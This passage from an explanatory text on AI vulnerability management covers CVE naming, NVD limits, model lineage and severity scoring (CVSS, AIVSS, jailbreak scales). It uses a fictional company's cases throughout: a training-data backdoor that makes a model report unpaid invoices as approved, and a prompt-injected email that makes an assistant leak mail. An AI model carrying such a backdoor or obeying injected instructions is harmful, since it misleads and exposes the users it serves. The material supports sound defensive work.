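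A report about a model's behaviour, such as the mail leak, should also include the full test record, so Dunmere can repeat the trials and compare the two success rates before deciding how urgently to respond.

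## Naming and tracking vulnerabilities across models, versions and datasets

Once Dunmere has confirmed a vulnerability, everyone who has to act on it needs to know they are referring to the same one. Two finders may describe a fault so differently that neither recognises the other's report, and a customer who runs hundreds of programs can't check each one against a written description. CVE identifiers largely solve both problems for ordinary software, but it is much less clear what an identifier should name when the fault is in a model.

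### What a shared identifier does

The CVE Program issued its first identifiers in 1999. By 28 October 2026 its list contained 397,187 published records, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and write the records, often for their own products. *Never Emitted* (2026) counts 543 CNAs in August 2026.

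Scanners depend heavily on these records. A typical scanner works out which version of a program a server is running and then looks that version up. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a simple lookup links version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server to CVE-2017-9788. The scanner can identify the vulnerability this way without attacking the server, but, as in the Ollama case, it cannot find a match until a record exists.

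Patching rules depend on identifiers too. If a US government regulation requires agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD and requires a CVE identifier for every entry. So a federal agency may have no duty in practice to patch a vulnerability that has no CVE identifier.

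Many vulnerabilities never get an identifier. If an administrator accidentally lets every user change a server's system files, that server is vulnerable, but the software is not at fault, so other people who run it have nothing to patch.

### Identifiers for learning algorithms

In a 2020 thought experiment, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They began with algorithms, such as gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce errors. CERT/CC had warned in a note, VU#425163, that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers that the attackers choose. CERT/CC gave the note an internal number but no CVE identifier.

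CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent because it names a flaw in the MD5 hash function itself, not in any particular program. Programmers once widely used MD5 to check that nobody had altered a file. Researchers learned to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a malicious file could pass for a harmless one.

The CVE rules allow a single identifier to cover every product that uses a specification if the specification cannot be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. For example, floating-point arithmetic has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to avoid them. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules called for one identifier covering every system trained that way. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*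 (2024) keep this distinction and still cite the MD5 case.

It is harder to say who would have to fix a vulnerability in gradient descent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the MD5 specification and could therefore act as its vendor, and programmers could switch to a stronger hash function. Gradient descent has no owner, and it makes little sense to hold the researchers who described its neural-network version in the late 1980s responsible for maintaining it. There was also no secure replacement, so the identifier would have stayed open indefinitely.

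It would also have been hard to act on. Vendors rarely disclose which algorithm trained a model, so scanners could not have found the affected products, and security teams would have had to label their own systems by hand. An organisation that had committed to fixing every CVE-listed vulnerability promptly would have had to break that commitment or stop using neural networks.

Several CERT/CC analysts therefore preferred to call the problem a weakness type, which warns designers without requiring anyone to install a patch. Spring and colleagues made no recommendation, because the rules favoured assigning an identifier but many professionals did not. The analysts' view seems more practical, since an identifier that applies to almost every neural network cannot help an owner decide which network to replace.

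### Identifiers for trained models

A trained model is more like a conventional product because it has a version, a publisher and files that people download. As part of a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues invented "CVE-tee", an identifier for a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two object detectors. A record about particular detectors and a particular attack could include more specific advice, such as changing the cameras, than a record about gradient descent could.

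It is hard to decide which models such a record should cover. The developers of Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors, released it in one programming language and then another, and other people rewrote it for several machine-learning libraries. Many of these versions were trained on the same public collection of images. They may be similar enough to share an identifier, but somebody would have to find and test them all.

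Spring and colleagues expected models to need at most several hundred identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019. That estimate looks much too low given how many model variants people now publish on Hugging Face. Spring and colleagues also noted that every trained model was then vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have had identifiers for unfixed vulnerabilities from its first day. Researchers who thought this reflected badly on their work might have stopped sharing models.

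NVIDIA's 2025 case against giving models identifiers sorts most proposals into three categories:

- Flaws in an application or framework, such as insecure handling of users' sessions. These deserve CVE identifiers, but for the software around the model.
- Supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights and poisoned datasets. NVIDIA would track these with supply-chain security measures.
- Statistical behaviours, such as memorisation, bias and susceptibility to altered inputs. NVIDIA would deal with these in the design of the application.

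It compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets database commands past a poorly written web application. The database works as designed when it runs the commands, and the vulnerability is in the application that let them through. By the same reasoning, an application should control who can query its model and check what the model produces.

To decide whether a problem in a model should get an identifier, NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no.

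Suppose, however, that Dunmere had published its fine-tuned model on Hugging Face before discovering the planted documents. The model is meant to summarise invoices accurately, but an attacker can make it report an approval that never happened. Other models summarise the same invoices correctly, and anyone with the faulty file can fix the problem by replacing it. The answer to both questions is therefore yes. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored models may warrant CVE-level tracking, but says that checks on a model's origin and authenticity are often better. Such checks would not help here, because Dunmere made the model and any signature on it would be valid.

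NVIDIA's two questions are a better guide than its categories, and they also give reason to doubt the third category. If one version of a model repeats a customer's password, the fault is specific to that version, which the publisher can withdraw.

Even with an identifier, a scanner that searches by hash would miss most derivative models. It could recognise Dunmere's published file, but slight fine-tuning is enough to change the hash.

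### What the CVE Program allows

The CVE Program's current rules leave room for both views. Version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024, forbids CNAs to decide a case solely because a product uses AI. A CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, but may not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. This suggests that a legitimate model poisoned by an outsider could count as vulnerable, while a model built to do harm would not, although the rules do not discuss models in that passage. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign an identifier.

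Dunmere's published model could therefore receive one, but that would depend on the CNA's judgement, and CNAs disagree. The Program has an AI working group, formed in August 2024 according to the security company Zafran. The group surveyed its members about specific cases and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to notes from the CVE Board (2025).

According to the minutes of a CVE Board meeting, the group had drafted a playbook by October 2025 for organisations that release AI products. The playbook covers unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection, and it places most problems in applications. Participants at the meeting asked for more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They also supported publishing case studies, which might do more than further definitions to make CNAs' decisions consistent.

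The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find with AI in any kind of software. A person would have to validate each finding, and a supplier with no CNA of its own would have 72 hours to choose one before the AI company could assign the identifier. The trial may produce many more records, but it does not settle whether a flaw in one of those companies' own models should receive an identifier.

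Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined how many AI vulnerabilities the list already contained. The study covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, far too many to read by hand. Maugeri built a system of AI agents on an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted each record into one of three groups:

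| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks that exploit AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

The system then matched the records in the last group to NIST's list of attacks on AI. Some kinds of attack had few records, though coverage had improved since 2024. Short CVE descriptions may also omit a connection to AI, and Maugeri recommends adding the full security advisories to future studies.

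The totals depend heavily on what counts as AI-related. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports 2,130 AI vulnerabilities in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's records, which is more than Maugeri found over the whole period. Both counts omit flaws that nobody submits or that a CNA rejects, so neither measures how many vulnerabilities AI systems have.

### Weakness types and the AI Vulnerability Database

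Every CVE record must state a type of vulnerability, preferably a CWE entry. The mail leak fits CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection. The T-shirt fits CWE-1039, which covers inputs altered to fool a recognition system. CWE-1039 was the only entry for attacks on machine learning when Spring and colleagues wrote their paper. They compared it with a list of 11 such attacks from researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, and concluded that CWE needed at least ten more entries.

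MITRE has since added some AI-specific weakness types to CWE. PointGuard AI's *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* describes one of them, CWE-1426, which version 4.15 introduced for failing to check a generative model's output. According to Cisco, a CWE working group on AI now reviews proposed entries through a public repository. But none of the four AI-specific types on MITRE's April 2026 list describes misbehaviour learned from planted training data. A CNA would have to file Dunmere's backdoor under a more general type, where someone looking for poisoned models might not find it.

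The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts problems that fall outside the CVE definition. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it, and contributors submit the entries, each of which gets its own identifier. AVID's classification covers poor performance as well as security, and it keeps vulnerabilities separate from reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID also focuses on the development of AI systems and does not yet cover deployment, where the mail leak arises. It is useful for studying kinds of failure, but Dunmere could not rely on it to learn about new vulnerabilities in the models it uses.

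*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a new, dedicated database linked to structured descriptions of each model's components. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) suggests that developers number the safety hazards in their own systems until a central body exists, but acknowledges that this could produce overlapping identifiers and confusion. If five companies numbered the same jailbreak separately, a customer who used all five models would have to work out that the five records described one problem.

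### AI libraries and the shrinking of the NVD

Even when a vulnerability has a CVE identifier, a scanner may fail to match it to a product. For years NIST added details missing from these records to the NVD, including standard product names and severity scores. *Never Emitted* explains that most scanners use the NVD's copy of a record instead of the original.

NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer do this for every record. Submissions had increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear the backlog. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three kinds of vulnerability, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists:

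- those in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited;
- those in software that the federal government uses;
- those in "critical software", such as operating systems, web browsers and network security tools.

The other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not schedule work on them. It also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into this group. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to add details to a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

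The critical-software categories do not include AI. A library falls under them only when software in one of the categories contains it and needs it to operate. A popular library such as PyTorch may still qualify if federal agencies use it, but a flaw in an obscure model loader may have to wait until attackers exploit it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some potentially high-impact vulnerabilities.

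The NVD can take months to add product details to vulnerability records, even for large vendors' products. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined recent vulnerabilities in products from companies in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful security model. Of the vulnerabilities published after the project expanded in June, 71% had product details on 10 September 2026 and 93% had them by 28 October. These figures include products in NIST's priority categories, so records for small AI libraries may well take longer.

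Dunmere can depend less on the NVD by also checking its packages against GitHub's Advisory Database, which lists vulnerabilities in open-source packages. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat recommended package URLs, standard names that show where a package came from. A company that puts these names in its bill of materials can search for them without guessing which of several product names a record uses.

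In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system. In September CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE Program, proposed ways to measure the quality of CVE records but set no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

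### Inventories, bills of materials and lineage

A public record is useful to Dunmere only if the company knows whether it has the affected component. Spring and colleagues found that organisations often do not list trained models among their assets. Dunmere should start with an inventory with a separate entry for each version of each model. Each entry should give a hash of the weights, the model's source, the person responsible for it, and every place it runs. Longpre and colleagues note that users often cannot see the version of a hosted model, so entries for hosted models will be less exact.

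An AI product's bill of materials has to include datasets and base models as well as software packages. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both link a component to a CVE identifier, but *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that neither connects that component to the models it helped to produce. Model cards contain no CVE information.

This gap matters because the software used to train a model is often not included in the finished product. Suppose a vulnerability in a training library could have let an intruder alter weights while Dunmere was fine-tuning its assistant. A scan of the deployed assistant would not detect the vulnerability, because customers never receive that library. Dunmere would need to know which models it had trained with the vulnerable version.

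*TAIBOM* proposes a format that records these connections. Each trained system refers to its training code, weights and settings, and each of these has its own version and cryptographic signature. An investigator can then start from a vulnerable library and find the models trained with it, and a changed signature would reveal tampering. The format's designers made the comparison with SPDX and CycloneDX themselves. Signatures prove only that the records are unaltered, so if an engineer forgets to list a dataset, the signed record will still omit it.

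Lineage extends the same idea over time. For each dataset, Dunmere should record the sources, processing steps and versions. For each model, it should record the parent model, the exact dataset versions used in training and any other model whose outputs served as training data. It has to record all this when it downloads or trains the model, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. Lineage can't fill gaps in other people's records, such as those for the base model.

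### Tracing Dunmere's planted documents

Suppose a customer notices that one of Dunmere's summaries describes an unpaid invoice as approved. Dunmere finds the odd phrase in the invoice's footer and searches its training documents for it. The phrase leads to three websites and 60 planted documents. The company then works forward from those documents:

1. It uses the source records to find every document from the three websites, including any that do not contain the phrase.
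2. It looks for those documents in every version of every dataset. Hashes will find exact copies, but cleaning a document changes its hash, so Dunmere also needs the original document numbers.
3. It lists the models trained on each affected dataset.
4. It adds all models derived from those models, whether by further training, compression, merging or training on outputs.
5. It tests each model with the trigger phrase, then uses the inventory to find out where the affected ones run.

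The first version of Dunmere's dataset, Business 1, has 12,000 documents and none of the planted ones. Business 2 has 20,000, including all 60. The trace produces these results, with each summarising model tested on 100 unapproved invoices that contain the phrase:

| Model | How Dunmere made it | False approvals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail 1 | Fine-tuned the base model on Business 1 | 0 of 100 | Unaffected |
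| Mail 2 | Fine-tuned the base model on Business 2 | 94 of 100 | Affected |
| Mail 2 Compact | Compressed Mail 2 | 91 of 100 | Affected |
| Mail 2 Legal | Trained Mail 2 further on contracts | 38 of 100 | Affected |
| Mail Lite | Trained a different base model on summaries that Mail 2 wrote | 0 of 100 | Unknown |
| Sorter | Trained a classifier on Business 2 to put emails in folders | Not applicable | Unknown |

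Mail 1 is a control. It has the same base model as Mail 2 but was not trained on the planted documents, so its result suggests that the backdoor came from Business 2, not the base model.

Mail Lite was not trained on the planted documents, but it could have learned the behaviour from Mail 2's summaries if any of the summarised emails contained the phrase. Dunmere cannot check because it deleted those emails to protect its customers' privacy. One clean test would not show that Mail Lite is unaffected, since a model with a false-approval rate of 2% would pass 100 independent trials about 13% of the time. Sorter was trained on the documents but writes no summaries, so Dunmere needs to test whether the phrase changes where Sorter files an invoice.

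"Affected", "unaffected" and "unknown" are also the labels that CVE records use for products. The CVE rules say that CNAs should resolve an unknown status within a reasonable time. Dunmere's own record now looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Internal identifier | DUN-2026-07 |
| Vulnerability | A phrase in an invoice's footer makes the model report the invoice as approved |
| Cause | 60 planted documents from three websites |
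| Dataset | Business 2; planted documents not yet removed |
| Affected models | Mail 2, Mail 2 Compact, Mail 2 Legal, with hashes of their weights |
| Still to be resolved | Mail Lite, Sorter |
| Deployments | Mail 2 and Mail 2 Legal on Dunmere's servers; Mail 2 Compact on four customers' servers |
| Evidence | The documents, the customer's invoice and the complete test logs |
| Public identifier | Requested |

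The loader flaw and the mail leak have separate records, following the CVE rule that vulnerabilities should have different identifiers if developers can fix them independently. Cleaning Business 2 and repairing the three models are also separate jobs, but Dunmere keeps them in one record with a status for each, so that nobody closes the record when only the documents have been removed.

Dunmere has a good reason to request a public identifier, because four customers have to replace their own copies. The CVE rules recommend one when people other than the supplier need to act. Dunmere is not a CNA, so it would have to request the identifier from a CNA whose scope covers its product.

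However, a CVE record for Dunmere's models would not reach everyone at risk. The three websites are public, so other developers may have collected the same documents for unrelated models, and they would have no reason to look up a vulnerability in an email assistant. Spring and colleagues left open whether a training dataset should be able to receive its own identifier, but even that would not cover individual documents on the web. Dunmere can publish the addresses and hashes of all 60 documents in its security advisory so that other developers can search their own collections for them.

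## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

Dunmere now has three confirmed vulnerabilities: the backdoor, the faulty loader and the mail leak. Its engineers can't work on all three at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. For ordinary software, many teams begin with each vulnerability's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10.

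### What a CVSS score measures

An analyst using version 4.0 of CVSS rates 11 properties of a vulnerability. Five concern the difficulty of the attack. The other six concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems that the attack can reach through it. Dunmere's security team might rate the mail leak like this:

| Property | Rating | Reason |
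|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker only has to send an email |
| Attack complexity | Low | There is no defence to get past |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack works with the product's normal settings |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | Passive | The customer asks for an ordinary summary |
| Confidentiality of the vulnerable system | Low | Some of one customer's mail leaks |
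| The other five impact ratings | None | The attack alters and disables nothing |

The official formula gives these ratings a base score of 5.3, which is medium. High scores start at 7.0 and critical ones at 9.0.

A base score describes the worst case and is the same for everyone who runs the product. The formula in FIRST's version 4.0 specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, initially assumes the most severe values for threats and for the user's environment. Each user can then replace these values. The threat rating reflects whether attackers have exploited the vulnerability or have a working exploit to copy, and the environmental ratings reflect how much the affected system matters to that user. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding both, but many people skip this step. Rapid7 (2023) says the base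 score is the one commonly used and warns against assessing risk with it alone.

### Where learned faults fit badly

The mail leak succeeded in 31 of 100 trials, but CVSS has no rating for how often an attack works. The closest property, "attack requirements", covers conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control, and its only values are "none" and "present". A strict analyst could count the model's randomness as such a condition and choose "present" instead of "none", which would cut the base score from 5.3 (medium) to 2.3 (low). That drop would be hard to justify, because an attacker can make up for the randomness by sending a few more emails.

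An analyst also has to decide what counts as part of the affected system. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance, advises analysts to consider everything an AI agent can reach through its tools and other agents. This changes whenever a customer connects a new tool. The affected system is even harder to define for the backdoor, because the same fault is in Mail 2, Mail 2 Compact and Mail 2 Legal, which run in different places and do different work.

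The damage also depends on what the system can do and who or what acts on its output. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, which is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool. In an agent, the same flaw could let an attacker make the agent read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. Dunmere's backdoor only wastes a few minutes if a clerk checks every invoice, but if payment software acts on the summary, the attacker gets paid.

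CVSS does not measure the harm some flaws cause. A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon may not harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system, so an analyst who applied CVSS strictly would score it 0.

### Severity, exploitation and urgency

Attackers may ignore a severe vulnerability and use a moderate one every day. Two public sources help defenders judge the risk of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, and NIST now gives these priority when it adds details to the NVD.

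Both cover only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. The mail leak has none, so Dunmere can't look up its probability of exploitation, and its absence from the catalogue is no evidence that it is safe. Even when a vulnerability has an identifier, its probability and catalogue status are the same for every organisation. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that defenders also need to know whether attackers can reach the vulnerability in their own environment. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security company, added that weaknesses can become more serious in combination, which separate scores do not reflect.

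Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed with CISA, uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much harm would follow. The answers lead to an action, which in CISA's version ranges from "track" (fix the problem on the normal schedule) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

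A decision tree suits learned faults better in one respect, because the analyst doesn't have to express uncertain answers as precise numbers. Two organisations can also reach different decisions about the same vulnerability without either being wrong. However, the tree assigns the same action to many vulnerabilities and doesn't rank them. The CVE Program recommends adding SSVC analysis to records where practical, and suggests that language models could attempt it when there are too many records for people to analyse.

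### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March, and it was still the current version in July. The idea behind it is that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. For Dunmere's assistant, the ratings might be:

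| Feature | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 1 | It sends mail without asking the user |
| Powerful tools | 1 | It can send any text to any address |
| Control through ordinary language | 1 | Text determines which tools it uses |
| Use of context | 1 | The contents of the inbox guide its actions |
| Unpredictability | 1 | The same email works in 31 of 100 trials |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record its actions but not its reasons |
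| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 1 | It has the permissions of whichever customer it serves |
| Work with other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own tools or instructions |

The ratings add up to 7.0. OWASP then calculates an uplift, which fills part of the gap between the base score and 10:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

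AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two close together because many attacks on agents are written in plain language, and because AI can quickly turn a published demonstration into an attack. Dunmere has a working malicious email, so it uses 0.97:

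uplift = (10 − 5.3) × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 3.2

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. With no mitigation, the mail leak scores 5.3 + 3.2 = 8.5, which is high. Partial mitigation lowers this to 7.0, still high, and strong mitigation lowers it to 5.7, which is medium. OWASP tells analysts to assume there is no effective mitigation unless they can show otherwise.

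OWASP also gives advice for cases where the uplift is much larger than the base score. In one example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The base score is 2.1, but the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the main problem is the agent's freedom, and that patching the underlying flaw would achieve little. It recommends restricting the agent's tools, shortening its memory or requiring more human approval. This advice is also sound for Dunmere, although Dunmere's uplift is smaller than its base score.

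### Problems with the formula

AIVSS adds and multiplies ratings that show only an order. A rating of 1 for memory means more memory than 0.5, but nobody has shown that the step from 0.5 to 1 adds as much risk as the same step for autonomy. OWASP acknowledges part of this problem by telling users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent because both are critical. But the formula still adds the ten ratings as if they were measurements.

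OWASP says that the uplift can substantially change the order in which a team should fix vulnerabilities. Its own ten examples barely show this. Apart from ties, only one pair changes places: vulnerabilities with base scores of 7.4 and 7.1 end up at 9.3 and 9.4, which OWASP would treat as equally urgent. Meanwhile, the scores bunch together at the top:

| Severity | By CVSS base score | By AIVSS |
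|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, and all of them assume no mitigation, so a real set of findings would probably be more varied. Still, a team that already has too many urgent problems may end up with even more.

The mitigation factor can change a score far more than any of the ten features. If a vulnerability has a base score of 10, the uplift cannot raise it further, and strong mitigation multiplies it by 0.67, giving a final score of 6.7. Nothing with strong mitigation can score above medium, even if a failure of that mitigation would give an attacker complete control. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong mitigation can take a critical vulnerability's final score well below it. The framework's designers agreed on 0.67 among themselves, and OWASP calls it provisional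 and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, a team that lowers a score this way should keep the evidence that the mitigation is strong and show the unmitigated score beside the final one.

The formula also responds poorly to the remedy that OWASP recommends. Suppose Dunmere takes away the assistant's ability to send mail. The ratings for autonomy and tools fall to 0, the factor sum falls to 5.0, and the score drops only from 8.5 to 7.6. But the leak can no longer happen, so the team should also recalculate the base score, which becomes 0. The formula then gives

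(10 − 0) × 0.50 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9,

a medium score for a vulnerability that no longer exists. In practice, Dunmere would close the record instead of scoring it again. AIVSS may help to rank open vulnerabilities, but a lower score is poor evidence of a successful fix.

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, doubts that most organisations can use the system. Scoring requires detailed knowledge of the agent's design, which usually only its developer has, and of its permissions, which its customer may control. Westcott also points out that OWASP wants a new assessment after any change that may affect the risk, and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of those releases could have affected the risk, a customer would have had to rescore each vulnerability at least 15 times.

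The 3% is Westcott's assumption, and his employer sells a competing approach based on monitoring software as it runs. He also says AIVSS works only for vulnerabilities with a published CVE record. That seems too strict, because anyone can calculate a CVSS score, and OWASP's own examples are invented scenarios without CVE identifiers. His point about divided knowledge is more persuasive, because Dunmere knows how its assistant works but only the customer knows whether payment software reads the summaries.

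### Severity scales at Microsoft and elsewhere

Some companies use fixed rules instead of a formula. Microsoft (2023) added AI vulnerabilities to the guide its security staff use to rate reports, so that outside researchers could discuss severity in the same terms. Microsoft's table bases severity mainly on who would suffer and what data they would lose:

| Vulnerability | Circumstances | Severity |
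|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Does the same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only influences the model's output | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Poisoned model or data | Affects decisions about other users or content they see | Critical |
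| Poisoned model or data | Affects only the attacker | Low |
| Reconstruction of training data | Confidential / general / public data | Important / moderate / low |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

Dunmere's backdoor would be critical under these rules, because other people read the false summaries. The mail leak would be critical if the assistant summarised new mail automatically, but probably only important if the customer had to request a summary, even though a customer who requests one every morning faces much the same risk.

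The rules are quick to apply and leave less room for argument than ten separate ratings, but they can give the same rating to vulnerabilities with different consequences. A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish and one that makes it approve false invoices would both be critical if other users saw the output. Microsoft considers how easy an attack is, but its table gives no thresholds, so how a 31% success rate affects the rating is a matter of judgement.

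SD Times' *Bugcrowd announces rating taxonomy for LLMs* describes how Bugcrowd, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, set its baseline ratings in 2023. Its engineers started with industry guidelines, then considered how often clients accepted each kind of report, what priority they gave it and how often they excluded it. The ratings therefore partly reflect what clients are willing to pay for, and jailbreaks will look less serious if most clients exclude them.

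Jailbreaks themselves need a different scale, because the main danger is what an attacker can do with the model's help. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks related to hacking in July 2026, with levels from 0 to 4. It combines four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
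- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the first rating is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other properties. Staff may raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

The level can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but companies have to recheck old ratings. A level may also drop only because similar tools have spread among attackers.

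The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, wants a scale all developers can share. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* reports that the Forum's draft scale uses much the same four properties. The draft groups them under severity and likelihood before combining them. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

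0DIN, a bounty programme for AI models, calculates its score from 0 to 10 differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* weights the share of vendors affected at 25%, the share of models at 15%, the range of forbidden subjects at 30% and the quality of the answers at 30%. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% average quality, scores 6.95. The formula does not include what the attacker gains, so a jailbreak that extracts widely available information from many models could score highly at 0DIN and get level 0 from Anthropic.

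### Whether two people would give the same score

No published study appears to have measured how consistently people score AI vulnerabilities. The nearest evidence, from ordinary software, is NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), which compares HCL's ratings of its own vulnerabilities with those of NIST's analysts. HCL and NIST agreed on 194 of 320 individual ratings (60.6%). For one vulnerability, HCL rated the loss of confidentiality as low, while NIST rated it as high because the record included nothing that limited the loss. One company's results are weak evidence about other companies, and a vendor may have reasons to rate its own flaws as less severe.

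The same disagreement could easily arise over the mail leak. Dunmere rated the loss of confidentiality as low, but a week of private mail might contain contracts or medical news. A high rating would be at least as defensible. Together with the earlier question about randomness, this gives three possible scores for one malicious email:

| Ratings | CVSS base | AIVSS without mitigation |
|---|---|---|
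| Randomness counts as an attack requirement | 2.3 (low) | 7.5 (high) |
| Dunmere's original ratings | 5.3 (medium) | 8.5 (high) |
| Loss of confidentiality rated high | 7.1 (high) | 9.1 (critical) |

AIVSS narrows the differences between scores, mainly by pushing every score towards 10. It also adds ten more ratings for people to disagree about. OWASP's examples don't always follow its definitions. For example, it defines opacity as the difficulty of tracing an agent's decisions, but it gives a case of faked identity the top opacity rating because the victim can't detect the deception.

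AI can help with scoring if people use it carefully. At the CVE Program's forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models tend to overstate severity when asked for a single score, and may do better if they assess each CVSS property against its definition. Dunmere's staff could use the same method, with two people rating each property separately, writing down their reasons and discussing only the ratings on which they differ. Later readers could then see whether the analysts had disagreed about the facts or about the meaning of a category.

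### An order for Dunmere's repairs

Scoring takes time that a team could spend on repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That is a good reason to patch Dunmere's loader immediately, since the patch is only a few lines long. The argument is weaker for a model, where a repair can take much longer and damage other abilities. For the backdoor and the mail leak, the company therefore has to decide separately what it can do today and what can wait:

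| Vulnerability | Signs of exploitation | Who could attack | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A customer received an invoice containing the phrase | Anyone who knows the phrase | Offer affected customers Mail 1, the last unaffected version |
| Mail leak | None found | Anyone who can email a customer | Make the assistant ask before sending mail |
| Loader | None found | Anyone who can get it to open a file | Patch the code |

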